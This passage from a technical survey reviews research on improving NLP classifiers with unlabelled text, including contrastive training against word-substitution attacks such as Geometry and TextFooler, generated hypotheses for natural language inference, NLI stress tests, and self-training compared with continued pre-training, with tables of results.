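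Meng and colleagues compared each text with thousands of others by keeping a queue of representations from recent batches. The length of the queue mattered little, as increasing it from 8,192 to 32,768 representations lowered the success rate of one attack only from 77.8% to 76.5%.

### How the attack chooses words

A pair teaches the model little if it already treats both versions alike. Meng and colleagues therefore looked for "hard positives", altered versions whose representations are far from the original's. Their program, the Geometry attack, repeats these steps:

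1. Calculate the direction v in which the text's representation would have to move to raise the contrastive loss fastest.
2. Find the most influential word, meaning the one whose embedding has the largest gradient.
3. Have BERT propose up to 25 words for that position, and discard any whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.5. The embeddings used for this check place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
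4. Try each remaining candidate and keep the one that moves the representation furthest along v.

Only movement along v counts in the last step. If v points along the first of two coordinates, a candidate that moves the representation by (2, 0) ranks above one that moves it by (1, 3), although the second movement is longer. During contrastive training, the program replaced at most 10 words (15 in film reviews) and never more than a fifth of the text.

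In one article about insurance fraud, word substitution changed "underwriters" to "agents", "pleaded guilty" to "testified guilty", and "misdemeanors" to "violations". The details differ, but the article is still business news, so the original and altered versions are a sound pair for training a topic classifier.

The Geometry attack took 0.44 seconds per news article, compared with 2.48 for TextFooler. It can also process many texts in parallel, so Meng and colleagues could generate new attacks on the current model for every batch.

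### Results with and without labels

The experiments covered AG's News, IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and DBpedia's Wikipedia entries. After contrastive training, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the labelled training set, either in the ordinary way or with supervised adversarial training. The adversarial training used the Geometry attack to alter the labelled texts to raise the classification error.

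They tested the classifiers with this version of the Geometry attack and with three others. TextFooler (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019, *Is BERT Really Robust?*) replaces words with close neighbours in an embedding space. PWWS uses synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and BAE-R uses words predicted by BERT. The table gives attack success rates.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Contrastive, back-translation | Contrastive, Geometry | Supervised adversarial | Contrastive (Geometry) and supervised |
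|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, Geometry | 86.2% | 80.6% | 76.5% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 87.6% | 84.6% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 23.5% |
| AG's News, PWWS | 63.6% | 63.1% | 55.9% | 26.1% | 24.7% |
| AG's News, BAE-R | 17.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| IMDB, Geometry | 98.7% | 93.3% | 84.2% | 51.4% | 48.7% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.0% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 99.2% | 95.1% | 87.8% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
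| IMDB, BAE-R | 54.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 31.8% |

Contrastive training with the Geometry attack helped against every attack on all four datasets and never changed ordinary accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Back-translation, which alters a text by translating it into another language and back, was less effective. It barely helped against PWWS and BAE-R on AG's News.

Contrastive training on unlabelled data improves robustness much less than supervised adversarial training, which requires labels. Under the Geometry attack on AG's News, ordinary fine-tuning gives an adversarial accuracy of about 13%. Contrastive training raises this to 22%, supervised adversarial training to 75%, and the two together to 77%. On IMDB, the corresponding figures are about 1%, 15%, 45% and 47%. A developer who already has labels would therefore get most of the protection from supervised adversarial training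 alone.

The ratio depends on the attack, though. On AG's News, contrastive training achieved about 15% of the supervised reduction against the Geometry attack. Against PWWS on IMDB it achieved 57%, mainly because the supervised reduction was much smaller there. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, also found that supervised gains can transfer poorly to other attacks. On IMDB, their training cut the success rate of their own attack on BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, but cut TextFooler's rate only from 85.0% to 66.0%. On a set of short film reviews, TextFooler's rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

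Adding contrastive training to supervised adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rate in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, by between 0.8 and 3.3 percentage points. The consistency suggests a real effect, but Meng and colleagues report only one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs. On IMDB they attacked only 1,000 reviews, so the 2.7-point improvement against the Geometry attack is close to the sampling error.

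Measurements of the representations help explain why contrastive training adds so little to supervised adversarial training. On AG's News, contrastive training reduced the average distance between the representations of an original article and its attacked version from 2.4 to 1.8. Supervised adversarial training reduced it to 0.7, and adding the contrastive stage left it at 0.7.

### The task's own texts and an unrelated pool

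None of these gains came from additional text. Meng and colleagues used the labelled training set without its labels for contrastive training, then fine-tuned on the same texts with their labels. The results therefore measure the value of another way of training on the same material. That material was also already curated, since the 120,000 news articles on four topics and the 25,000 film reviews had been assembled for this task.

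In one experiment, Meng and colleagues ran contrastive training on outside text, the 560,000 DBpedia entries, and then fine-tuned on AG's News or IMDB in the ordinary way.

| Dataset and attack | No contrastive training | DBpedia pool | Task's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, Geometry | 86.2% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 87.6% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| IMDB, Geometry | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
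| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.0% | 95.7% | 87.8% |

(The paper's prose attributes the fall from 98.7% to 92.3% to TextFooler, but in its table those are the Geometry figures. The 76.9% for AG's News differs from the earlier 76.5%, apparently because this run used a shorter queue.)

For IMDB, the DBpedia pool was 22 times as large as the set of film reviews but produced less than half the improvement against the Geometry attack, 6.4 points instead of 14.5. For AG's News, it produced three-quarters of the improvement that in-domain text did. The difference may arise because DBpedia entries are more like news articles than film reviews. They are factual and short, averaging 67 words compared with 292 for an IMDB review. The experiment can't separate the effect of subject matter from that of length.

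The large improvement required both film reviews and hard positives. Contrastive training on back-translated IMDB reviews left the Geometry attack with a success rate of 93.3%, about the same as training on hard positives made by attacking unrelated DBpedia entries.

Meng and colleagues conclude that much larger unlabelled collections might be needed for bigger gains. They wanted to try BookCorpus or all of Wikipedia but lacked the computing power. Their results give at least as much reason to think that relevance matters, since the reviews did better with less than a twentieth as many texts. DBpedia's entries had also already been sorted into 14 categories that don't overlap, so it was not a raw pool. The method has not been tested on unsorted text, either before or after filtering.

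### SCAT

*SCAT* (Wu and Yeung, 2023) also combines contrastive learning with word substitution, and its gains look much larger. SCAT makes two copies of each unlabelled text and replaces about 30% of the words in each with random words from the vocabulary. It then finds the 30% of words in one copy that most influence the contrastive loss and uses BERT to generate 48 replacements for each. After removing antonyms, it picks a replacement at random, because searching for the worst one would take too long. The model learns to give similar representations to the two random copies and this attacked version.

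Like Meng and colleagues, Wu and Yeung took their unlabelled texts from the task's own training set. They then froze BERT's weights and trained only a small classification layer on the labelled texts, whereas Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. The table shows results for BERT on AG's News, from tests in which BERT-Attack could not use antonyms.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, TextFooler | Adversarial accuracy, BERT-Attack |
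|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.3% | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Two random copies, frozen | 92.5% | 38.1% | 52.2% |
| Three random copies, frozen | 92.7% | 44.4% | 55.9% |
| SCAT, frozen | 92.2% | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| SCAT, then fine-tuned (one run) | 95.4% | 21.5% | 33.7% |

On AG's News, SCAT raised adversarial accuracy under TextFooler from 16.6% to 45.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.1 points. On DBpedia, it raised adversarial accuracy from 20.1% to 48.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points. The attacked copy contributed little to the TextFooler result on AG's News, since replacing it with a third random copy still gave 44.4%. When BERT-Attack was allowed to use antonyms, training with three random copies did clearly better than SCAT, with 41.9% adversarial accuracy against 31.7%.

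Freezing the weights made a much bigger difference. When Wu and Yeung fine-tuned all the weights of one SCAT model, its adversarial accuracy under TextFooler dropped from 43.8% to 21.5%, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 8 points below ordinary BERT's. More of the gain survived on DBpedia, where the fully fine-tuned model reached 36.7% under TextFooler. Wu and Yeung suggest that fine-tuning on unaltered texts overwrites the robust weights. They fine-tuned for up to 50 passes through the data, so a shorter run might have preserved more. They also didn't test ordinary BERT with frozen weights, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from freezing alone.

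Once both models are fully fine-tuned, the two studies agree fairly well. Meng and colleagues' success rates for TextFooler on AG's News imply a rise in adversarial accuracy from about 11.7% to 18.2%, or 6.5 points. The comparable rise for SCAT is 4.9 points.

The two papers seem to disagree about supervised adversarial training, but Wu and Yeung tested a weak form of it. They attacked the labelled texts once, before training, and reused the results. BERT trained this way had an adversarial accuracy of only 29.0% under TextFooler, compared with 43.8% for the frozen SCAT model. Meng and colleagues also tried this shortcut. On AG's News, it left TextFooler with a success rate of 59.4%, compared with 25.1% when they attacked the current model in every batch.

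Wu and Yeung also tried making the random copies with synonyms chosen the way TextFooler chooses them. Adversarial accuracy rose to 63.4% under TextFooler, but under BERT-Attack it was 30.2%, lower than for ordinary BERT. If they had tested with TextFooler alone, this would have looked like the best method in the study.

Both teams trained their final classifiers on all the available labels, including 120,000 for AG's News. Unlabelled text should help most when labels are scarce, as they were in the image experiments that hid most of them, but neither team tested that case.

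### Whether the substitutions preserve meaning

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether the attacks preserve meaning. Crowd workers rated 100 word substitutions from each of four attack programs, shown with the surrounding text. For 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 13% of those from PWWS, the average rating was at least "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived. An attack usually replaces several words. If each of three replacements has a 24% chance of being acceptable, all three are acceptable only about 1% of the time. Hauser and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate that 96–99% of successful attacks change the meaning.

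That doesn't mean 96–99% of the "errors" are correct answers, because replacing "underwriters" with "agents", for example, doesn't change the article's topic. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to label the whole text and found a much smaller effect.

The gains against PWWS are nevertheless hard to interpret. When Hauser and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.5 between the old word and the new one, PWWS's success rate against ordinary BERT on AG's News fell from 65.0% to 16.4%. Meng and colleagues ran PWWS without this limit, so most of the successful attacks behind their initial 63.6% rate probably used looser substitutions. Part or all of the 7.7-point improvement may therefore come from texts that a stricter test would exclude.

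Hauser and colleagues also describe a defence that needs no pool. During fine-tuning they added copies of the labelled texts with important words randomly replaced by similar ones, which cut TextFooler's success rate on AG's News from 85.0% to 52.4%. At test time they also made eight randomly altered copies of each text and added up the classifier's scores, which cut the rate to 3.9%. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. However, the attack seems to have targeted the classifier without this test-time step, and an attack that took the step into account would probably succeed more often.

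### Newer models and other attacks

Neither result appears to have been repeated on newer language models or under stronger attacks. Two studies from 2024 come close.

Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024), in *RobustSentEmbed*, ran contrastive training on a million Wikipedia sentences, perturbing embeddings instead of replacing words. They then fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks and tested it with five attack programs. One of these, TextFooler, had an average success rate of 37.1% against their model and 72.6% against a model trained with SimCSE, an earlier contrastive method that makes its pairs without an attack. This difference is much larger than the one Meng and colleagues obtained from DBpedia, and suggests that general text can be useful with a better training method. But SimCSE also learns from unlabelled text, and the comparison includes neither ordinary fine-tuning nor supervised adversarial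 training, so it does not show how much of the robustness comes from the unlabelled text itself.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested larger models with a version of the Geometry attack but left out the contrastive stage. On IMDB, the attack succeeded 13.5% of the time against a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, far below the 98.7% that Meng and colleagues reported for BERT. The rate was also only 23.0% for an OPT model about as small as BERT, so size can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rates to the design of Llama and OPT, which generate text one word at a time, since T5 models with a different design were much easier to fool. They had also adapted the attack to work on models that answer a prompt, which may have made it less effective against some of them. Contrastive training would have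 less room to improve a classifier that already resists most attacks, but measuring the benefit would require an experiment that adds it to such a model.

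## Sentence-pair tasks, where unlabelled text lacks half the input

Self-training and contrastive training both start from unlabelled texts that are complete inputs. Such texts barely exist for natural language inference, in which a classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (it conflicts with the premise) or neutral (it may or may not be true). Newspapers and encyclopedias contain many possible premises but no matching hypotheses. For the standard datasets, crowd workers read each premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. iPET's sentence pairs came from such datasets, so both halves already existed.

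In *Learning to Infer from Unlabeled Data*, Sadat and Caragea (2022) tried pairing each premise with a random sentence, but the classifier labelled almost every pair neutral. Searching a large corpus for related sentences would have taken too much computation. They therefore trained a language model to write the missing hypotheses.

### Generating the second sentence

The model was BART, which had learned to reconstruct damaged text. The method has five steps:

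1. Fine-tune a separate copy of BART for each category, using only the labelled pairs in that category. The premise is the input and the hypothesis is the output.
2. Have every copy write a hypothesis for every unlabelled premise. The new pair's provisional label is the category of the copy that wrote it.
3. Train a BERT classifier on the labelled pairs and any generated pairs accepted so far.
4. Draw a random batch of generated pairs, with equal numbers from each category, and have the classifier predict their labels.
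5. Accept a pair if the prediction matches the provisional label and the classifier's confidence is at least 0.9. Then return to step 3.

With a threshold this high, the two filters in step 5 amount to one condition, where c is the provisional label:

p(c | premise, hypothesis) ≥ 0.9

On the RTE dataset, Sadat and Caragea lowered the threshold to 0.7 because very few pairs passed the higher one. Rejected pairs stay in the collection and may pass in a later round.

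Machine-written hypotheses may have quirks that human-written ones lack. The "de-biased" version of the method therefore trains the classifier on the generated pairs first and the human-labelled pairs second, so that the final adjustments come from human-written text. Another variant adds noise by back-translating both sentences of each accepted pair. Because this happens after filtering, the method doesn't check that the reworded pair still has the same label.

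### One premise through the pipeline

One premise in the MNLI experiment is about a woman who "was born in North Carolina and went to high school in Westbury, N.Y." The three copies of BART wrote these hypotheses:

| Provisional label | Generated hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Westbury, N.Y, is where she was born, and graduated from high school. |
| Neutral | Her parents did not approve of her choice of education. |
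| Contradiction | She is from New Jersey, where she attended college. |

The neutral label is right and the contradiction label is arguable, but the entailment label is wrong because the woman was born in North Carolina. Sadat and Caragea still include the entailment hypothesis among their examples of meaningful ones.

A good classifier would label that pair a contradiction, and the pair would be removed because the labels disagree. But inference classifiers tend to predict entailment when two sentences share many words, as these do. A classifier with this bias might give entailment a probability of 93%, and the pair would then enter the training set with the wrong label and strengthen the bias. The paper doesn't report which of its example pairs passed.

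If the neutral pair passes, back-translation might change its hypothesis to "Her parents disapproved of the education she chose", which keeps the pair neutral. The next de-biased classifier would train on this version before the human-labelled pairs.

Entailments seem to be the hardest category to generate. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave several language models the same instructions as crowd workers and checked 100 of the resulting pairs per category. They agreed with 84% of GPT-4's entailments, 99% of its neutral pairs and all its contradictions. For Llama 2, the figures were 73%, 98% and 98%.

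### Results on four datasets

Sadat and Caragea used all the labelled training pairs in RTE (about 2,500) and SICK (4,500), and 6,000 pairs each from the much larger SNLI and MNLI. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over three runs, of macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category.

| Training | RTE | SICK | SNLI-6K | MNLI-6K matched | MNLI-6K mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
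| BERT, labelled pairs only | 60.90 ± 2.99 | 84.63 ± 0.66 | 78.47 ± 0.26 | 68.76 ± 0.56 | 70.05 ± 0.73 |
| UDA (consistency training) | 58.31 ± 2.17 | 84.40 ± 0.57 | 78.78 ± 0.61 | 69.46 ± 0.08 | 71.05 ± 0.42 |
| Self-training, random hypotheses | 63.28 ± 0.85 | 84.93 ± 0.18 | 78.31 ± 0.52 | 68.58 ± 0.36 | 70.21 ± 0.64 |
| Self-training, generated hypotheses | 64.18 ± 2.10 | 85.02 ± 0.32 | 79.46 ± 0.25 | 71.57 ± 0.34 | 73.03 ± 0.47 |
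| De-biased | 67.98 ± 1.78 | 85.77 ± 0.06 | 80.04 ± 0.35 | 72.22 ± 0.61 | 74.02 ± 0.29 |
| De-biased with noise | 68.32 ± 2.03 | 85.51 ± 0.33 | 80.31 ± 0.21 | 72.99 ± 0.10 | 74.48 ± 0.22 |

The de-biased version gained 7.1 points on RTE, and more than half of that came from training on the human-labelled pairs last. The runs varied widely, but the gain was about three and a half times its standard error. On MNLI-6K, de-biased training with noise gained 4.2 points on matched texts and 4.4 on mismatched ones, and the runs varied much less. The gain on SICK was about a point and was not statistically significant.

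Noise raised the scores of de-biased self-training on three datasets but lowered those of ordinary self-training on three. Sadat and Caragea suggest that back-translation leaves some pairs with the wrong label, and that finishing training on human-labelled pairs corrects the effect.

### Why consistency training did poorly

*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* by Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) introduced UDA, a form of consistency training that alters texts by back-translation. With 20 labelled film reviews, UDA had an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which was trained on 25,000. All six of the paper's language tasks involved single texts, but Sadat and Caragea applied UDA to the pairs that BART had generated, back-translating both sentences in each pair.

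On RTE, UDA scored 2.6 points below BERT trained on labelled pairs alone. That difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it is stronger evidence that UDA did not help than that it did harm. On MNLI-6K, UDA gained 0.7 and 1.0 points.

Xie and colleagues require that an altered text keep its label, which is harder to ensure for pairs. For example, the premise "The hall was nearly full" entails the hypothesis "The hall had empty seats". If back-translation drops "nearly", the premise contradicts the hypothesis, though its topic label would stay the same. The penalty also preserves the model's wrong predictions, and BERT made many on RTE.

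Even hypotheses written by people don't help if the classifier has learned too little from its labelled examples. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (2021) tested consistency training with ten labelled and 5,000 unlabelled examples per category, taken from existing datasets. Back-translation raised accuracy on news topics from 78.8% to 82.1%, but accuracy on the sentence-pair tasks stayed close to chance, going from 49.8% to 51.6% on RTE and from 35.2% to 35.3% on MNLI.

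The way the text is altered also matters. Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, trained classifiers to decide from sentences in medical articles whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. UDA with back-translation scored 7.5 F1 points below training on labelled data alone, while UDA with random word replacement scored 6 points above it. They suspect that the translation models, which had not been trained on scientific text, caused the drop.

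UDA also did better in a later experiment on RTE. In *VerifyMatch*, Park and Caragea (2024) used Llama 3, a larger model, to write the hypotheses, and UDA reached 65.53%, compared with 60.90% for BERT. Better hypotheses may explain the improvement, but Park and Caragea also altered the pairs differently. They report both figures as accuracy, yet their BERT score is identical to the macro F1 from 2022, so the comparison may mix two measures.

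### Agreement between two labels

When Sadat and Caragea removed the agreement filter and kept only the confidence threshold, macro F1 on MNLI-6K fell from 73.11 to 72.58 on matched texts and from 74.66 to 74.31 on mismatched texts. The filter therefore accounts for perhaps half a point of the total gain of more than four points, and the paper reports no spread for this comparison. Using one BART model for all three categories lowered the matched score by about as much, because the model often generated the same hypothesis for each category.

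Agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct, because the two labels aren't independent. BART and the classifier learn from the same labelled pairs, and after the first round the classifier also learns from BART's output. The classifier could learn to recognise the style of each copy of BART and match the provisional label without comparing the two sentences.

Such cues are common in generated hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT classifiers on the hypothesis alone, and the classifiers were 86–96% accurate on model-written data, compared with 72% on the human-written original. In the training set that GPT-4 wrote, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times, and 92% of hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. Sadat and Caragea did not run this test on BART's hypotheses, but the benefit of training on human-written pairs last suggests that those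 hypotheses had similar cues.

Later methods used the pairs that this filter would discard. Park and Caragea mixed the representation and label of each one with those of a human-labelled pair. Leaving out the pairs with conflicting labels lowered accuracy on matched MNLI from 74.20% to 71.87%. *Leveraging Moment Injection for Enhanced Semi-supervised Natural Language Inference* (Park, 2025) kept every pair with its label from Llama 3 and adjusted the pair's representation to resemble that of a labelled pair. Using the classifier's labels instead lowered accuracy from 74.73% to 71.87%. So when the generator is strong, a conflict may more often be the classifier's mistake than the generator's.

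Generating more pairs did not always help. In Park and Caragea's experiments, accuracy on RTE fell from 71.03% with 15,000 generated pairs per category to 68.19% with 60,000.

### The stress tests

Sadat and Caragea tested robustness with the collection from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018). It has six kinds of test, five of which come in matched and mismatched versions, making eleven in all:

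- **Antonymy** replaces a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story".
- **Numerical reasoning** changes quantities in sentences from algebra problems.
- **Word overlap** adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- **Negation** adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- **Length mismatch** adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.
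- **Spelling** swaps two letters in a word of the hypothesis or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for BERT trained only on labelled pairs, then for the de-biased version with noise. It gives the matched versions; the mismatched ones all changed in the same direction.

| Test | RTE | SICK | SNLI-6K | MNLI-6K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 8.5 → 1.3 | 55.3 → 28.9 | 18.4 → 7.1 | 8.0 → 17.7 |
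| Numerical reasoning | 38.7 → 34.1 | 25.8 → 25.1 | 28.8 → 34.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Word overlap | 65.1 → 66.4 | 34.5 → 38.0 | 42.7 → 50.9 | 43.7 → 46.3 |
| Negation | 64.1 → 68.0 | 39.7 → 43.8 | 51.1 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 59.1 |
| Length mismatch | 61.8 → 65.5 | 44.4 → 47.8 | 54.2 → 58.0 | 66.3 → 70.4 |
| Spelling | 66.7 → 67.0 | 42.1 → 44.0 | 49.1 → 53.3 | 64.8 → 68.4 |

Sadat and Caragea conclude that their method does better on the distraction tests (word overlap, negation and length) and on spelling. That is true except for the negation test on MNLI-6K, where accuracy fell by more than 3 points.

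On MNLI-6K, the gains on the other distraction tests and on spelling were between 2.7 and 4.1 points, no larger than the 4.2-point gain on unaltered text. The classifier improved at the task, but the added phrases and misspellings lowered its accuracy at least as much as before. The word-overlap result for SNLI-6K is better evidence of robustness, because accuracy rose by 8.3 points, about twice the improvement in macro F1 on unaltered MNLI pairs.

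The classifier trained on RTE with generated pairs did badly on antonyms, labelling nearly 99% of the antonym pairs as entailments. Sadat and Caragea note that both models generally score below chance on antonyms and numbers, but on SICK the original BERT was well above the 33% expected from guessing, and their method removed that advantage. One possible cause is that generated entailments often repeat most of the premise, which teaches the classifier to rely on shared words. *VerifyMatch* had a similar weakness. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, on HANS, a set of pairs in which shared words are a misleading sign of entailment.

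All eleven tests are fixed, so none involved an attacker who responds to the model. Naik and colleagues analysed the errors of one model from 2017, wrote rules based on them and applied the rules to existing sentences. An attacker could choose another phrase. When Naik and colleagues trained a network on examples containing "and false is not true", it was 68.9% accurate on the negation test but only 49.0% accurate when the added phrase was "green is not red". *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) likewise reports that a small number of training examples can eliminate the drop in accuracy on the word-overlap and negation tests. Sadat and Caragea did not train on the test phrases, so such training does not explain their gains, but the tests still cover only a few known weaknesses.

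They also tested each classifier on the other datasets to measure its resistance to distribution shift. Macro F1 rose in 13 of 15 combinations. The largest drop was from 60.85 to 54.36, when the classifier trained on MNLI-6K was tested on SICK.

### What the researchers had to curate

Sadat and Caragea present their method as a way to use unlabelled data without additional annotation. It still required a good deal of preparation:

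- **Premises.** They matched the source to each task. RTE's original premises came from Wikipedia and news, so they took new ones from Wikipedia and a news dataset. For SICK they used one of the collections of image captions from which it was made. For SNLI and MNLI they used premises from the rest of the training set, which other researchers had already selected.
- **Generators.** RTE needed two copies of BART and the other datasets three, all trained on labelled pairs.
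- **Filters.** Both filters needed a trained classifier, and the confidence threshold had to suit the dataset.
- **Balance.** Each premise received one hypothesis per category, and each batch contained equal numbers. The filters could still accept more pairs from one category than another.
- **Development set.** A separate set of labelled pairs determined when to stop and which of up to 100 rounds produced the best classifier.

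A raw pool of comments contains few examples of a rare category, but a generator can write as many as the developer wants. The generator must first learn that category from labelled examples, though, and here it had thousands. A modern language model may also make the smaller classifier unnecessary. In Park's experiments, Llama 3 scored 68.88% on RTE without any training on the task, about the same as the de-biased BERT, although it scored only 58.87% on matched MNLI.

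For some sentence-pair tasks, unlabelled data includes both halves of the input. A guardrail that checks a chatbot's answers, for example, can be trained on stored prompts and responses. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained such classifiers on 2,000 labelled pairs and about 32,000 whose labels they had hidden. With the unlabelled pairs, the best F1 score for detecting harmful responses was 0.709, compared with 0.689 without them and 0.721 with all the labels.

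The method of altering the text again had to suit the task. On XSTest, a separate dataset, all three algorithms scored between 0.533 and 0.557 with back-translation, below the 0.641 from labelled pairs alone. Dinută and colleagues also had language models reword the texts while keeping any harmful intent. With these reworded texts, the best algorithm reached 0.672, but the other two remained below 0.641.

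## Self-training compared with continued pre-training

Pseudo-labels and consistency losses train a model on its own predictions, while continued pre-training trains it to predict words in the unlabelled texts. In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of method on the same unlabelled pools and found continued pre-training the safer choice when labels were scarce. They measured macro F1 on ordinary texts. Neither they nor the other researchers in this section tested their classifiers on adversarial inputs, so the evidence covers only scarce labels and distribution shift.

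### The two procedures

In self-training, a teacher model trained on the labelled texts assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled pool. A new student model learns from both sets and becomes the next teacher. A small labelled set may be unrepresentative, which biases the first teacher. Because the pool is usually much larger than the labelled set, the teacher's wrong pseudo-labels can outnumber the true labels in the student's training data and then influence the next set of pseudo-labels.

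Shi and colleagues compared this with what Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, call task-adaptive pre-training:

1. Collect the task's texts, labelled and unlabelled, and ignore the labels.
2. Hide 15% of the words at random and train the language model to predict them. Go through the texts 100 times, hiding different words each time.
3. Add a classification layer and fine-tune the model on the labelled texts.

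Continued pre-training on relevant texts raised the scores of RoBERTa, the language model used in both studies, by 0.5 to 4.4 points across all eight of Gururangan and colleagues' tasks. Errors enter mainly through the choice of texts. When they continued pre-training on a large collection from an unrelated field, scores fell on five of the eight tasks. On a task about partisan news, pre-training on computer science papers lowered F1 from 86.6% to 76.4%, although that test had only 65 articles. The fine-tuning that follows can also go wrong if the labelled texts are unrepresentative, as any fine-tuning can.

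### How a wrong pseudo-label is reinforced

Suppose a simple comment filter estimates the chance that a comment containing "knucklehead" is toxic as

(t + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of training comments containing the word and t is the number of those labelled toxic. Three labelled comments contain it, and two of them are friendly jokes, so the estimate is 2/5, or 40%. The pool has 20 comments in which "knucklehead" is the only clue, and all are insults. In the first round the filter labels ten of them harmless and adds them to its training set. The estimate drops to 2/15, or 13%. After the other ten it is 2/25, or 8%.

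The filter's confidence in the wrong answer has risen from 60% to 92% without any new evidence. A rule that accepts only pseudo-labels with at least 90% confidence would have excluded these comments at the start but would now include them. A real filter weighs many words together, so the error can also spread to comments that contain other insults.

When a model is trained to predict hidden words, unlike in self-training, its bad predictions never become training targets. If the model fills the blank in "Sword is a total ____" with "genius", the target is still the original word, "knucklehead", and it will be the same the next time the program hides that word.

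Larger models have the same problem with pseudo-labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that train on the majority vote among their own answers. When the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more common and the next vote more lopsided. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), taking the votes once, from a fixed earlier version of the model, made training more stable and kept performance about the same.

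However, repetition can help up to a point. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse a linear model that is refitted each round to its own predictions on new inputs. Each refit removes some of the noise left from the original labels, but also a little of the signal. In one setting of their formula, there are twice as many coordinates as examples, one direction has 25 times the variance of the others, the signal has length 1 along that direction, and the noise variance is 4. The expected squared error then falls from 4.1 to 1.1 after three rounds and rises again to 3.1 after ten.

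### Results on five datasets

Shi and colleagues tested five methods that they called self-training. All but one, Miyato and colleagues' virtual adversarial training (VAT), assign a category to the unlabelled text. FixMatch takes the model's prediction on a lightly altered text and, if the model is confident enough, uses it as the label for a heavily altered version of the same text. Dash and FlexMatch adjust the confidence threshold during training, and AdaMatch adds corrections for differences between the labelled and unlabelled texts. The alterations came from back-translation.

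The table gives macro F1 in per cent, averaged over five samples of labelled texts.

| Dataset and pool | Labels | Labels only | VAT | Four pseudo-label methods | Continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 23,000 | 20 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 93.2–94.4 | 86.9 |
| | 100 | 88.7 | 92.0 | 93.4–94.7 | 90.9 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences, 60,000 | 40 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 37.3–42.6 | 82.6 |
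| | 100 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 66.4–83.1 | 85.4 |
| AG News topics, 100,000 | 40 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 74.3–82.7 | 84.0 |
| | 200 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 88.2–88.8 | 88.7 |
| Amazon product reviews, 250,000 | 250 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 54.9–56.6 | 58.4 |
| | 1,000 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 58.8–59.3 | 60.6 |
| Yahoo question topics, 500,000 | 500 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 66.6–68.0 | 68.8 |
| | 2,000 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 68.7–69.6 | 71.5 |

Continued pre-training beat all five methods in only half of the ten settings. Self-training was clearly better on IMDB, where AdaMatch with 20 labels passed the 93.9% that RoBERTa reached with all 23,000 labels. But continued pre-training improved on training with labels alone in nine settings and lost only 0.6 points in the tenth. All four pseudo-label methods fell far below training with labels alone on SST-2 with 40 labels.

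The ranking by average depends heavily on one setting, SST-2 with 40 labels. Over all ten settings, continued pre-training averaged 77.8%, VAT 76.6%, training on labels alone 74.8%, and AdaMatch, the best of the other four methods, 73.8%. Without SST-2 at 40 labels, AdaMatch and continued pre-training both average about 77%, so the main argument for continued pre-training is that it rarely fails.

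### Small pools and very few labels

Shi and colleagues next varied the size of the unlabelled pool. They took the three smallest pools for each of four datasets, left out the lowest label counts, and compared FlexMatch and AdaMatch with training on labels alone. These two self-training methods did worse than labels alone in 33 of 66 comparisons, while continued pre-training did worse in none of 33. With 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled Yahoo questions, for example, labels alone gave 57.4%, continued pre-training 59.7% and FlexMatch 54.2%. With 500 labels, self-training needed about 20,000 unlabelled questions to match labels alone.

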